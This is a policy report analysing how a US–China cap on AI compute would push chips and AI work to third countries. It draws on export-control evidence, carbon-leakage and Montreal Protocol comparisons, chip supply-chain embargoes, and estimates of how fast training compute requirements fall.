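Other countries' compute would probably grow faster under a US–China cap than it does now. The United States received 78% of the world's new AI compute in the first half of 2026. If a cap stopped most of those purchases, chipmakers would look for customers elsewhere, and some developers and investors would go where they could still expand. In this report, "relocation" means this movement of chips, money and AI work to uncapped countries.

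Unlike the nuclear cuts after START I, a US–China compute cap would increase other countries' stocks while shrinking those of the two parties. When the United States and Russia dismantled warheads after the treaty, none went to Britain or France. Warheads have no open market, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers to transfer them to anyone. Russia did sell the uranium from thousands of old warheads, but American power stations bought it as reactor fuel. British and French warheads became a larger share of the total because the superpowers' arsenals shrank.

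### From a cap to a higher floor

Chipmakers reserve factory capacity many months in advance, so when a cap took effect, they would have chips on order that their largest customers could no longer install. They would offer these chips to buyers in uncapped countries, who would get them sooner or more cheaply. This would make it easier to equip the data centers planned in the Gulf and South Korea, and American AI developers that could not expand at home could become customers of those data centers.

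Distance would be little obstacle, because developers can use a data centre over a network from anywhere. Hmaidi and Chang gave an example in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress* in February 2025, when the US planned to limit chip purchases by some EU countries but not others. A cloud company with customers in Austria, which faced a quota, might build a data centre in Germany, which didn't.

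As other countries' compute grew, the US and China would reach the ratio at which they stop cutting earlier, so the floor would rise. If they then raised the cap, some demand would return to the two countries and relocation would slow. The cap would settle above the floor they had expected when they signed.

How much compute moves to other countries depends on what the cap counts. If it counts chips by location, an American cloud company could keep all its chips by shipping some abroad. If it counts chips by owner, shipping them abroad wouldn't help the company, but a foreign company could buy the chips it had to give up. A cap on training runs might barely reduce demand for chips, in which case only developers who wanted to do forbidden runs would have a reason to move abroad.

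Relocation would also have limits. Uncapped countries would need power stations and buildings for the extra chips, and these take years to build. Chipmakers that had lost most of their sales would order less from factories and might develop new chips more slowly, which would limit the chips available to buyers everywhere.

### The relocation rate

The relocation rate is the compute added in other countries for each unit that the cap removes at home, compared with what would have happened without a cap. If other countries add 3 chips for every 10 that the parties give up, the rate is 30%.

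The rate can be built into the earlier calculation of the floor. Let H be the American stock before the cut, T the third holders' stock, r the relocation rate and s the stopping ratio. If the United States cuts to a level C, third holders end up with T + r(H − C). Washington stops when this equals sC, which gives:

floor = (T + rH) / (s + r)

The table uses the latest shares of world compute, with 72 units for the United States, 10 for China and 18 for all third countries, and a stopping ratio of one-third. The relocation rates are illustrative. China is below the floor in every row with relocation, so only the United States has to cut. The last column assumes the United States compares itself with a single country, which starts with India's 1.6 units and receives all the relocated compute.

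| Relocation rate | Third countries' stock if the United States halves its own | That stock as a share of the remaining American stock | Floor, counting all third countries | Floor, counting one country that receives everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 50% | 54 | 5 |
| 10% | 21.6 | 60% | 58 | 20 |
| 30% | 28.8 | 80% | 63 | 37 |
| 60% | 39.6 | 110% | 66 | 48 |

A cap would reduce the world's compute even if 60% of the compute it removed moved to other countries. The United States would remove 36 units by halving its stock, and other countries would add fewer than 22. A government that cared only about the total would still think the cap worthwhile, but one that wanted to keep a lead over those countries would lose more, because its own compute would fall while theirs rose.

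When the United States counts all third countries together, relocation shrinks the cut it would accept from 25% of its stock to 19%, 13% or 9%, depending on the relocation rate. The drop is much larger in percentage points when it counts only the largest single holder. In that case, it could cut by 93% without relocation. If all the relocated compute went to one country, a relocation rate of 10% would reduce that cut to 72%, and a rate of 60% would reduce it to a third. In practice the compute would spread over several countries, but probably not evenly, since cheap power and friendly governments attract very large sites. The parties might therefore worry more about a single new hub than about the overall relocation rate.

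A freeze would also shift compute to other countries, even though neither party would have to scrap any chips. If American purchases stopped and other countries, including China, bought 10% of what the US had been buying, they would receive about 30 of every 100 units now sold, up from 22. Their purchases would about double if they bought 30% and about triple if they bought 60%.

### Chinese firms in South-East Asia

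No government has capped its own compute, so nobody has measured how much compute moves abroad under a cap. The nearest evidence comes from US export controls, which since 2022 have limited the chips that Chinese companies can buy. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for the best chips fell sharply in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where operators built data centres and rented the computing power to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

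Companies generally regarded the practice as legal. The United States had banned exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but its export control agency had also advised that renting out computing capacity was outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have moved some of their training to Singapore and Malaysia since April 2025, when Washington restricted a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* cites a Financial Times report on this shift. DeepSeek kept its training in China because it had already stockpiled many Nvidia chips. Under a cap, developers with enough chips for their plans would likewise have less reason to move training abroad.

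One of ByteDance's deals would let it use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, owned by Aolani Cloud. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* puts the hardware cost at more than $2.5 billion. If each chip counts for about 2.5 H100s, the cluster would equal about 90,000 H100s. Aolani had been renting older chips to ByteDance since February 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware when the plan became public. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators were expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia by August 2026.

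ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the share of compute that Chinese companies rent abroad at about a fifth in November 2026. It also estimates that rented clusters, at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, make up a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models. That is almost twice India's total stock. According to the Russian news site ServerNews, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a similar figure of 1 million for 2026 and, before the latest US rule, expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. In that forecast, the rented share of Chinese compute would rise from 22% to 32%.

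These figures don't give a relocation rate, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. The 1.2 million H100-equivalents rented abroad would imply a rate of 30% if the controls kept 4 million out of China, but 10% if they kept out 12 million. Counting all rented chips also overstates relocation, since ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and would need foreign data centres anyway. But the count understates relocation by missing chips that buyers illegally diverted into China.

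Singapore is a smaller example of a government limiting construction at home. It stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because electricity was short, and operators went to neighbouring Malaysia, where industrial power costs half as much or less. Data centres' direct contribution to the Malaysian economy grew from 900 million ringgit in 2021 to 14.1 billion in 2025, as ServerNews reported from the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes. The worldwide AI boom explains much of this growth, so we can't use it to calculate the rate at which construction moves abroad either.

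Companies may also seek compute in other countries before a limit takes effect. Reuters reported on 12 November 2026, citing three unnamed people, that Chinese companies were trying to reserve computing capacity abroad because they expected stricter American rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), one large cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity, and smaller laboratories were considering doing so in South-East Asia. Negotiations over a US–China cap could take years, which would give companies much more time to prepare.

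### The November 2026 licensing rule

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department published a rule against this kind of renting, and it took effect three days later. The rule has two main parts, according to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

One part covers data centres outside the United States that supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to these data centres. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and operators can't avoid it by splitting the work across linked sites (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content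 to consumers are exempt.

The other part requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if exporters report the shipments. Holland & Knight also describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for approved firms. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to chips.

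The rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to use chips in South-East Asia, but the exemption still lets Amazon or Microsoft build there. If a cap counted compute by location, American cloud companies could move compute there, and the United States would have to prevent this.

The day after the announcement, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later, Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* thought Beijing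 should hold off on new rare earth controls, which would wreck the two countries' trade truce. The deadline for renewing the truce is 10 January.

To limit how much compute a cap moves abroad, the two governments would have to control what companies do in third countries. Beijing currently rejects such control by Washington as "long-arm jurisdiction," though it might accept joint rules more readily than American ones.

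Early reports suggest that the rule has had some effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Reuters on a delay at Zhipu, a Chinese developer that reportedly lost access to chips, and Bloomberg on unused computing capacity in Asia. The unused chips are still in Asia, though, and if other developers rent them at lower prices, the move abroad caused by the controls on China will have increased the compute that third countries use. The same could happen if a cap drove American and Chinese developers abroad and the two governments later ordered them home.

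The rule may also be weak. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it. On 1 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report that Tencent would use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia through Nscale, a British company. That would be about 15,000 H100-equivalents, twenty times the threshold.

### Carbon leakage

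Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades. When a group of countries makes carbon emissions expensive, factories may move elsewhere, and the group's lower demand for coal and oil may make both cheaper for everyone else. The leakage rate is the rise in emissions outside the group divided by the cut inside it, so it has the same form as the relocation rate.

Branger and Quirion collected 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 modelling studies in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (2014). Most were between 5% and 25%, and the average was 14%. With a charge on the carbon content of imports, the average fell to 6%. At a relocation rate of 14%, the American floor in the example would be 59 units instead of 54, so the United States could cut by 18% instead of 25%.

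Actual leakage may be lower than the models predict. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market had moved manufacturing emissions abroad. But the EU gave many factories free permits, and the carbon price was low for much of the period studied. A strict compute cap would put far more pressure on companies to move abroad.

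Compute is also easier to relocate than heavy industry. Cement is expensive to ship, while a user in California can reach a chatbot in Malaysia with little delay. Governments would find the supply of advanced chips easier to control than that of coal and oil, though, because only a few companies can make the chips, while many countries produce the fuels. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever a factory emits it, so 14% leakage offsets only 14% of an emissions cut. With compute, the United States and China would care about who received it as well as how much moved.

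### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It initially required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the late 1990s. Its negotiators feared that production would move to countries that hadn't signed, so Article 4 required parties to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect in 1989. The parties later banned exports of CFCs to non-parties and imports of products containing them. A country that stayed out could keep making CFCs but would lose its largest markets.

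The treaty also gave countries incentives to join. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years. In 1990 the parties created a fund of $160 million for the first three years, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations.

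A US–China cap could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade ban by refusing chips to countries that accepted no limits. But CFCs were cheap industrial chemicals, and manufacturers soon found substitutes, so a country gave up little by joining the protocol. A government that sees AI as vital to its economy or defence might stay out of a cap even if it lost access to chips. Trade in AI is also harder to stop at the border. The parties to the protocol considered banning imports of goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, such as some electronics, and decided in 1993 that this wasn't practical. AI services pose the same problem, because a customer can't tell from a chatbot's answer which country's chips produced it.

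The CFC ban also worked because most of the large producing countries signed early. The treaty could take effect only once its parties accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. The United States and China hold more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute, so they would easily meet a similar threshold. But a ban on supplying non-parties would also depend on the Taiwanese firms that package most advanced AI chips.

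## Whether the two powers could hold others down through chip supply

Nearly all third holders buy AI chips that foreign companies design and manufacture. The earlier calculations assumed that third holders could keep buying, and the floor looks much weaker if they can't. In the example with 100 units of compute and a stopping ratio of one-third, the American floor rose from 54 units to 63 when 30% of the removed compute moved abroad. An embargo on third holders would keep the floor at 54, and the floor would then fall as their chips wore out.

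The United States and China could probably impose a chip embargo on other countries if they acted together, but it is much less certain that they would maintain it. The only detailed plan to cap chips in third countries was a US one from January 2025, and the next administration dropped it four months later.

### Who controls each step

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues, but it has no chip factories. It sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips use versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, and probably only two or three plants can run it. (The number is the name of a manufacturing generation. Lower numbers mean more densely packed circuits.)

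TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. Two or three companies dominate that market.

| Step | Main companies | Government with the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Processor design | Nvidia, also AMD, Google and Broadcom | United States |
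| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Light-sensitive chemicals for printing circuits | Several Japanese firms | Japan |
| Processor manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC and other Taiwanese firms | Taiwan |

Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could monitor such a narrow supply chain fairly easily and that a country would struggle to copy it in secret. They make an exception for China, which already produces some notable AI chips.

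The US government can restrict chip supply from foreign companies as well as American ones, because it claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology. Under its November 2026 licensing rule, foundries and packaging firms anywhere in the world now need a licence to hand over advanced chips if the designer lacks approved or authorised status, according to Holland & Knight. Israeli designers can't become authorised, so those without earlier approval face immediate disruption.

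But an embargo would need the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which are third holders themselves and could demand large concessions in return. Suppose South Korea agreed to withhold memory from other countries only if it could finish its planned site of 5.1 million H100-equivalents. At a stopping ratio of one-third, the American floor would then be about 15 million, half the present US stock.

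China would also have to trust a supply chain run largely by American partners. Taiwan is the hardest case because Beijing claims the island as its own territory and would object to Taiwan signing a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest modeling an arrangement for chips on Taiwan's nuclear one. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

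### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The administration wanted to stop China from getting chips or computing power through other countries. It also wanted to keep the most capable AI systems under the physical control of the United States and its closest allies, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025).

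The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies in the top tier, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, could buy as many chips as they wanted. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and could buy effectively none. Most of the world, from India and Poland to Yemen, was in the middle tier and faced limits.

The standard limit for a middle-tier country was 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A country that reached the limit in 2025 would have had to wait until after 2027 for more, though it could double the limit by signing an agreement with the US government. Orders of up to 1,699 H100-equivalents didn't count towards the limit.

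A company based in a middle-tier country could apply for a higher limit, which rose each year. To qualify, it had to meet strict security requirements, reduce its dependence on Chinese suppliers and win approval from four federal departments. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the maximum as 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

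The table's last column shows how far the United States could have cut its compute if each of these holders had been the largest outside a US–China cap, assuming a stopping ratio of one-third.

| Middle-tier holder | Limit in H100-equivalents | American floor |
|---|---|---|
| Country, standard limit through 2027 | about 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Country with a government agreement | about 100,000 | 300,000 |
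| Approved company, end of 2025 | about 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Approved company, end of 2026 | about 270,000 | 810,000 |
| Approved company, end of 2027 | about 320,000 | 960,000 |

Even at the highest of these floors, the United States could cut its present stock of compute by 97% and China by about three-quarters. But countries in the top tier had no limits, so the largest holder other than the two powers would probably have been an American ally. The Biden administration had no reason to limit its allies, but China would have a strong reason to insist on such limits under a US–China cap.

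American cloud companies could also build in middle-tier countries. They had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and other top-tier countries combined, and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. If the five largest American owners still hold 71% of the world's AI compute, 7% of their compute is about 2 million H100-equivalents, three times India's present total.

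CSIS describes the aim as keeping middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule set at training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The chip limits alone couldn't have guaranteed that, because 50,000 H100s working together at 40% of peak speed could finish such a run in about two months. Few countries would put all their chips into one run, and the rule separately restricted the training of the largest proprietary models abroad. But the same chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours.

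The limits would have become tighter because they were fixed while American stocks kept growing. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and to only 6,400 of the chips expected in 2027. If a US–China cap froze the two countries' stocks, fixed limits on everyone else would only keep the ratio between the two groups constant.

### Repeal and the Gulf licences

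On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it and told officials to stop work on enforcement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

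Chip and cloud companies had lobbied hard against the rule. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), and Oracle called it the most destructive rule ever to hit the American technology industry. Both had money at stake. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the 7% limit. CSIS had expected Trump to keep and expand the rule because it gave Washington something to bargain with, but he evidently preferred to bargain with one country at a time.

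Trump was in Riyadh on the day of the announcement, and Nvidia and Saudi Arabia's Humain made their first chip deal public there. Two days later in Abu Dhabi, he and the Emirati president unveiled the 5-gigawatt campus. Both countries still needed American licences for the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. That is about 90,000 to 130,000 H100-equivalents per company, depending on the conversion, so each of these first licences was close to the Biden rule's 2025 limit for an approved company.

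Washington had already used Gulf licences to get political concessions. It extended its chip controls to the Emirates in 2023. After months of negotiation, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and formed a partnership with Microsoft, and only then got access to Nvidia chips. The Carnegie Endowment describes the Diffusion Rule as an attempt to replace such deals with a standard procedure, because negotiating each one separately took too long.

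The United States can therefore still decide how fast the Gulf's compute grows, but there is no published limit on that growth. The Abu Dhabi campus, at its planned 20 million H100-equivalents, would be more than 60 times the Biden rule's final limit for one company. Exporters already needed licences for about 40 countries before the November 2026 rule, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). By refusing those licences, Washington could lower the floor that other countries' compute sets on US–China cuts. So far it has mostly used the licences to keep China out and win business for American companies.

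### Non-members under MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft treaty would control the supply chain much more strictly. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but non-members would face a presumption of denial, meaning the treaty's technical body would refuse a sale unless it had a strong reason to allow it.

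The draft is stricter about the machines that make chips. Selling them, even to a member, would need the consent of both the United States and China, the two initial members of the treaty's Executive Council. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can supply a country for much longer. They worry that a government might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. Members would also need permission to sell non-members other advanced chips, defined as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better.

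Non-members could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres, unless the members banned that too. Most governments could then use AI without owning many chips, which might make an embargo easier to accept. Renting wouldn't satisfy a government that wanted AI its rivals couldn't switch off.

If a non-member found chips anyway and tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, any member could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them in a military strike. The draft treats force as a last resort and obliges other members not to retaliate against measured action. It bases all this on the UN Charter's right to self-defence. Many governments would dispute that a data centre in a non-member country amounts to an armed attack.

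Scher and colleagues believe the coalition could remove the threat from any AI developers it failed to bring in by suppressing their work. Whether they are right depends on how frightened the two governments are. Leaders who expect superintelligence to kill everyone might accept a break with France or Japan to prevent it, but leaders who agreed to a cap to save money or reduce tension probably wouldn't.

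The nuclear precedents are mixed. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions, sabotage and airstrikes against Iran's nuclear programme as examples of governments acting to stop a dangerous technology. They also acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them without ever joining. An AI embargo would have one advantage over those efforts, because no country can yet make the most advanced chips without foreign suppliers. But many governments already own more than enough chips to break MIRI's limit, whereas North Korea had to produce its own plutonium.

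### Chinese chips as an alternative supply

Opponents of the Diffusion Rule argued that countries facing American limits would buy from Huawei instead. Biden's officials doubted this because, in January 2025, they saw no evidence that China could export large numbers of AI chips. Huawei didn't appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced chips, and China was still importing and smuggling foreign chips to meet its own demand.

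The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast at the time that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would deploy 14.3 million AI chips in the United States. The 910B was rated at 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of an H100. If all 1.8 million had been 910Bs, they would have equalled 500,000 to 720,000 H100s, and any 910Cs, which are faster, would raise that figure. These forecasts are old, and Chinese production has probably grown since.

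Even the low figure is comparable to India's entire stock today. China exported few chips because its own companies wanted them. A US–China cap could prevent those companies from adding more, which would leave Huawei's factories with few customers at home. Huawei would then have a strong reason to sell abroad, and Beijing would have to stop it.

Washington has tried to discourage buyers of Chinese chips by threatening them. On the day it announced the Diffusion Rule's repeal, the Commerce Department warned that using certain Ascend chips risked violating American export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The penalties could include prison and the loss of export privileges. Such threats work best on companies that need American technology or customers, and would have less effect on a state-owned data centre that ran entirely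 on Chinese equipment.

Third countries could also try to make their own chips. CSIS expected some of them to pool resources and design simpler chips for particular uses, perhaps based on RISC-V, an open chip architecture that any company can use without a licence. It thought they could build a mid-range alternative but not match Nvidia, and it said most of this work was still at an early stage. Even China, with a huge market and years of state funding, was one or two generations behind Nvidia in early 2025. Most countries would need much longer to get that far, and a supply ban would also deny them chipmaking machines.

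### Chips already abroad

An embargo wouldn't remove the roughly 7 million H100-equivalents that third countries already have. Most of these chips are new. If third countries' compute doubled every year before an embargo, half of their chips would be less than a year old and another quarter would be one to two years old.

Suppose each chip lasts five years. The stock would then shrink slowly at first:

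| Time after the embargo begins | Third countries' stock | American floor, counting all of them | American cut from today's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7.2 million | 21.6 million | 26% |
| 3 years | 5.4 million | 16.2 million | 44% |
| 4 years | 3.6 million | 10.8 million | 63% |
| 5 years | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Owners would probably keep their chips longer than five years if they couldn't replace them, so the real decline would be slower. The last row is also unrealistic because some smuggled or domestically made chips would appear by then. Still, the table suggests that an embargo could support deep American cuts only after three or four years, and only if both powers enforced it throughout.

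Buyers would also hurry to stock up before a ban started. The Diffusion Rule allocated each country's limit first come, first served, and CSIS expected governments to rush to secure their share. Countries that expected a complete ban would have a stronger reason to buy early.

The United States has some control over chips that have already left the country. Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data centre needs American permission before using chips it has already installed to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The United States could write a similar rule for countries that don't join a cap. It could also order American cloud companies, which own perhaps a third or more of the compute outside the United States and China, to shut down their foreign sites, but host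 governments might seize the chips first.

### Allies, sellers and joint enforcement

The reaction to the Diffusion Rule suggests how other governments would respond to an embargo. Almost two dozen NATO members were in the middle tier, including Poland and the Baltic states, which had been among the strongest supporters of American security policy. CSIS expected them to resent this, and thought wealthy middle-tier countries would gradually reduce their dependence on the United States, much as China did after Washington's 2019 sanctions on Huawei. The rule only limited middle-tier countries' supply, while an embargo would cut them off altogether unless they signed.

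Chip companies would have more reason to object than they did in 2025. The Diffusion Rule left their largest market, the United States, untouched. A cap would restrict sales in both the United States and China, and an embargo would then close most of the remaining market. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML could lose much of their revenue, and they would complain to their governments. Governments could compensate them, but none has proposed a way to pay for that.

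The two powers would also have to enforce the embargo together. Either could undermine it by selling chips (Nvidia for the United States, Ascend for China) to friendly countries. Each would be tempted to do so, because a friendly country's compute could help it against the other. A Chinese official might see little harm in a large data centre in Pakistan, for example, and an American official might feel the same about one in Japan.

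Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China could each still protect their friends, because inspections of suspicious sites and most other important decisions would need both countries' agreement. The draft does allow a member to act alone against a dangerous project, but an American strike on a Chinese partner, or a Chinese strike on an American one, could start the war that the treaty was meant to make less likely. Sanctions on North Korea had a similar weakness. China voted for several rounds, but in 2022, when its relations with Washington were much worse, it joined Russia in vetoing new ones.

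### British missiles and French ones

Britain and France are a useful comparison because Britain bought its missiles from the United States and France built its own. Britain makes its own nuclear warheads and submarines, but the United States could have ended Britain's missile force in the 1960s. In 1962 the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt, an American missile that Britain had planned to carry on its bombers, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had to persuade Kennedy to sell Britain Polaris missiles instead.

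Washington had much less influence over France. In the mid-1960s it refused to let American companies sell their most powerful computers to the French nuclear weapons programme. France responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a state programme to build up its own computer industry, and tested its first hydrogen bomb two years later. The embargo may have delayed the bomb, but it also gave France a reason to become less dependent on the United States.

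Most countries that hold AI compute today are closer to Britain's position. They rely on foreign chips, and making their own would be far harder than building a 1960s computer. Even France now plans to fill its largest data centres with imported chips. Cutting off supply could therefore hold back other countries more effectively than it held back France's nuclear programme, at least for several years.

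The United States never used its control over Britain's missiles to keep the British arsenal small. It sold Britain Trident while the Soviet Union was asking for limits on British forces. Britain was an ally, and its weapons added to the threat Moscow faced. Under a compute cap, Washington would have the same reason to keep supplying chips to Japan or Germany, unless Beijing refused to make its own cuts until those sales ended.

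## Open-weight models and the falling cost of training

Even if the United States and China stopped all chip sales to other countries, those countries could train more capable models each year on the chips they already had. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so reaching a given level of capability takes fewer FLOP over time. Some developers also publish their finished models, so others can download one and skip most of the training.

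Falling compute requirements matter most to a government that fears an outsider could build a dangerous system, because more outsiders will be able to build one each year even if nobody buys more chips.

### How fast the requirement falls

Estimates run from about 3 times a year to 60, partly because they measure different things.

The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. The compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, a little under a threefold fall each year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to about a twofold to fivefold fall each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of text,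 and not post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions or reason through problems.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Epoch AI researchers used a broader measure of capability that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 a year, with wide uncertainty. They estimated how much extra compute improves capability, using only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, and credited the rest of the improvement to better algorithms and data. As a check, they looked for models that matched an earlier one with less compute. This gave falls by factors of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but they consider this method quite unreliable.

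MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) makes the same direct comparison for models from 2023 to 2025 and treats it as more reliable. For each capability level on an Artificial Analysis index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. At the median level, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to levels with better data was 57-fold, which the paper rounds to 60.

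These last figures measure catch-up, or how cheaply others can repeat a capability once someone has reached it. Followers know the capability is possible and often know roughly how to achieve it. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which researchers call distillation. In an early example from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the smaller model kept 97% of the larger one's performance with 3% of the training compute.

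Direct comparisons are noisy, though. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train in early 2025, and that a new version of DeepSeek-R1 matched its score three months later with an eighth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given score would fall several thousandfold in a year, which is implausible. Most of the gap probably reflects differences between the two companies rather than three months of progress. Newer models may also have had more practice on the benchmarks, and reasoning models use additional compute when they run, which training FLOP doesn't include.

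*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a final estimate of 20 times a year for catch-up algorithmic progress, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A commenter who criticized the method still expected the lowest cost of matching one particular DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold within a year. The Epoch AI newsletter's best guess, for all training compute, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

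The rate that applies depends on what a cap is for. An outsider repeating what American companies have already done benefits from the catch-up rate. A rate between 3 and 10 times is probably a better guide for an outsider trying to surpass every existing model, because it has nobody to copy.

### A fixed cap

Suppose a capability needs 10^25 FLOP of training compute today, and that requirement falls by a factor of k each year. Then 10^24 FLOP will be enough after 12 × log(10) / log(k) months.

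| Fall in FLOP each year | Source of the rate | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^21 |

If the two governments adopted MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP today, it would forbid anyone to train a model with this capability from scratch. Between 7 and 25 months later, the training run would need little enough compute to be allowed. At the fastest rate of decline, it would need less than 10^22 FLOP after two years, and MIRI's draft doesn't require monitoring below that level.

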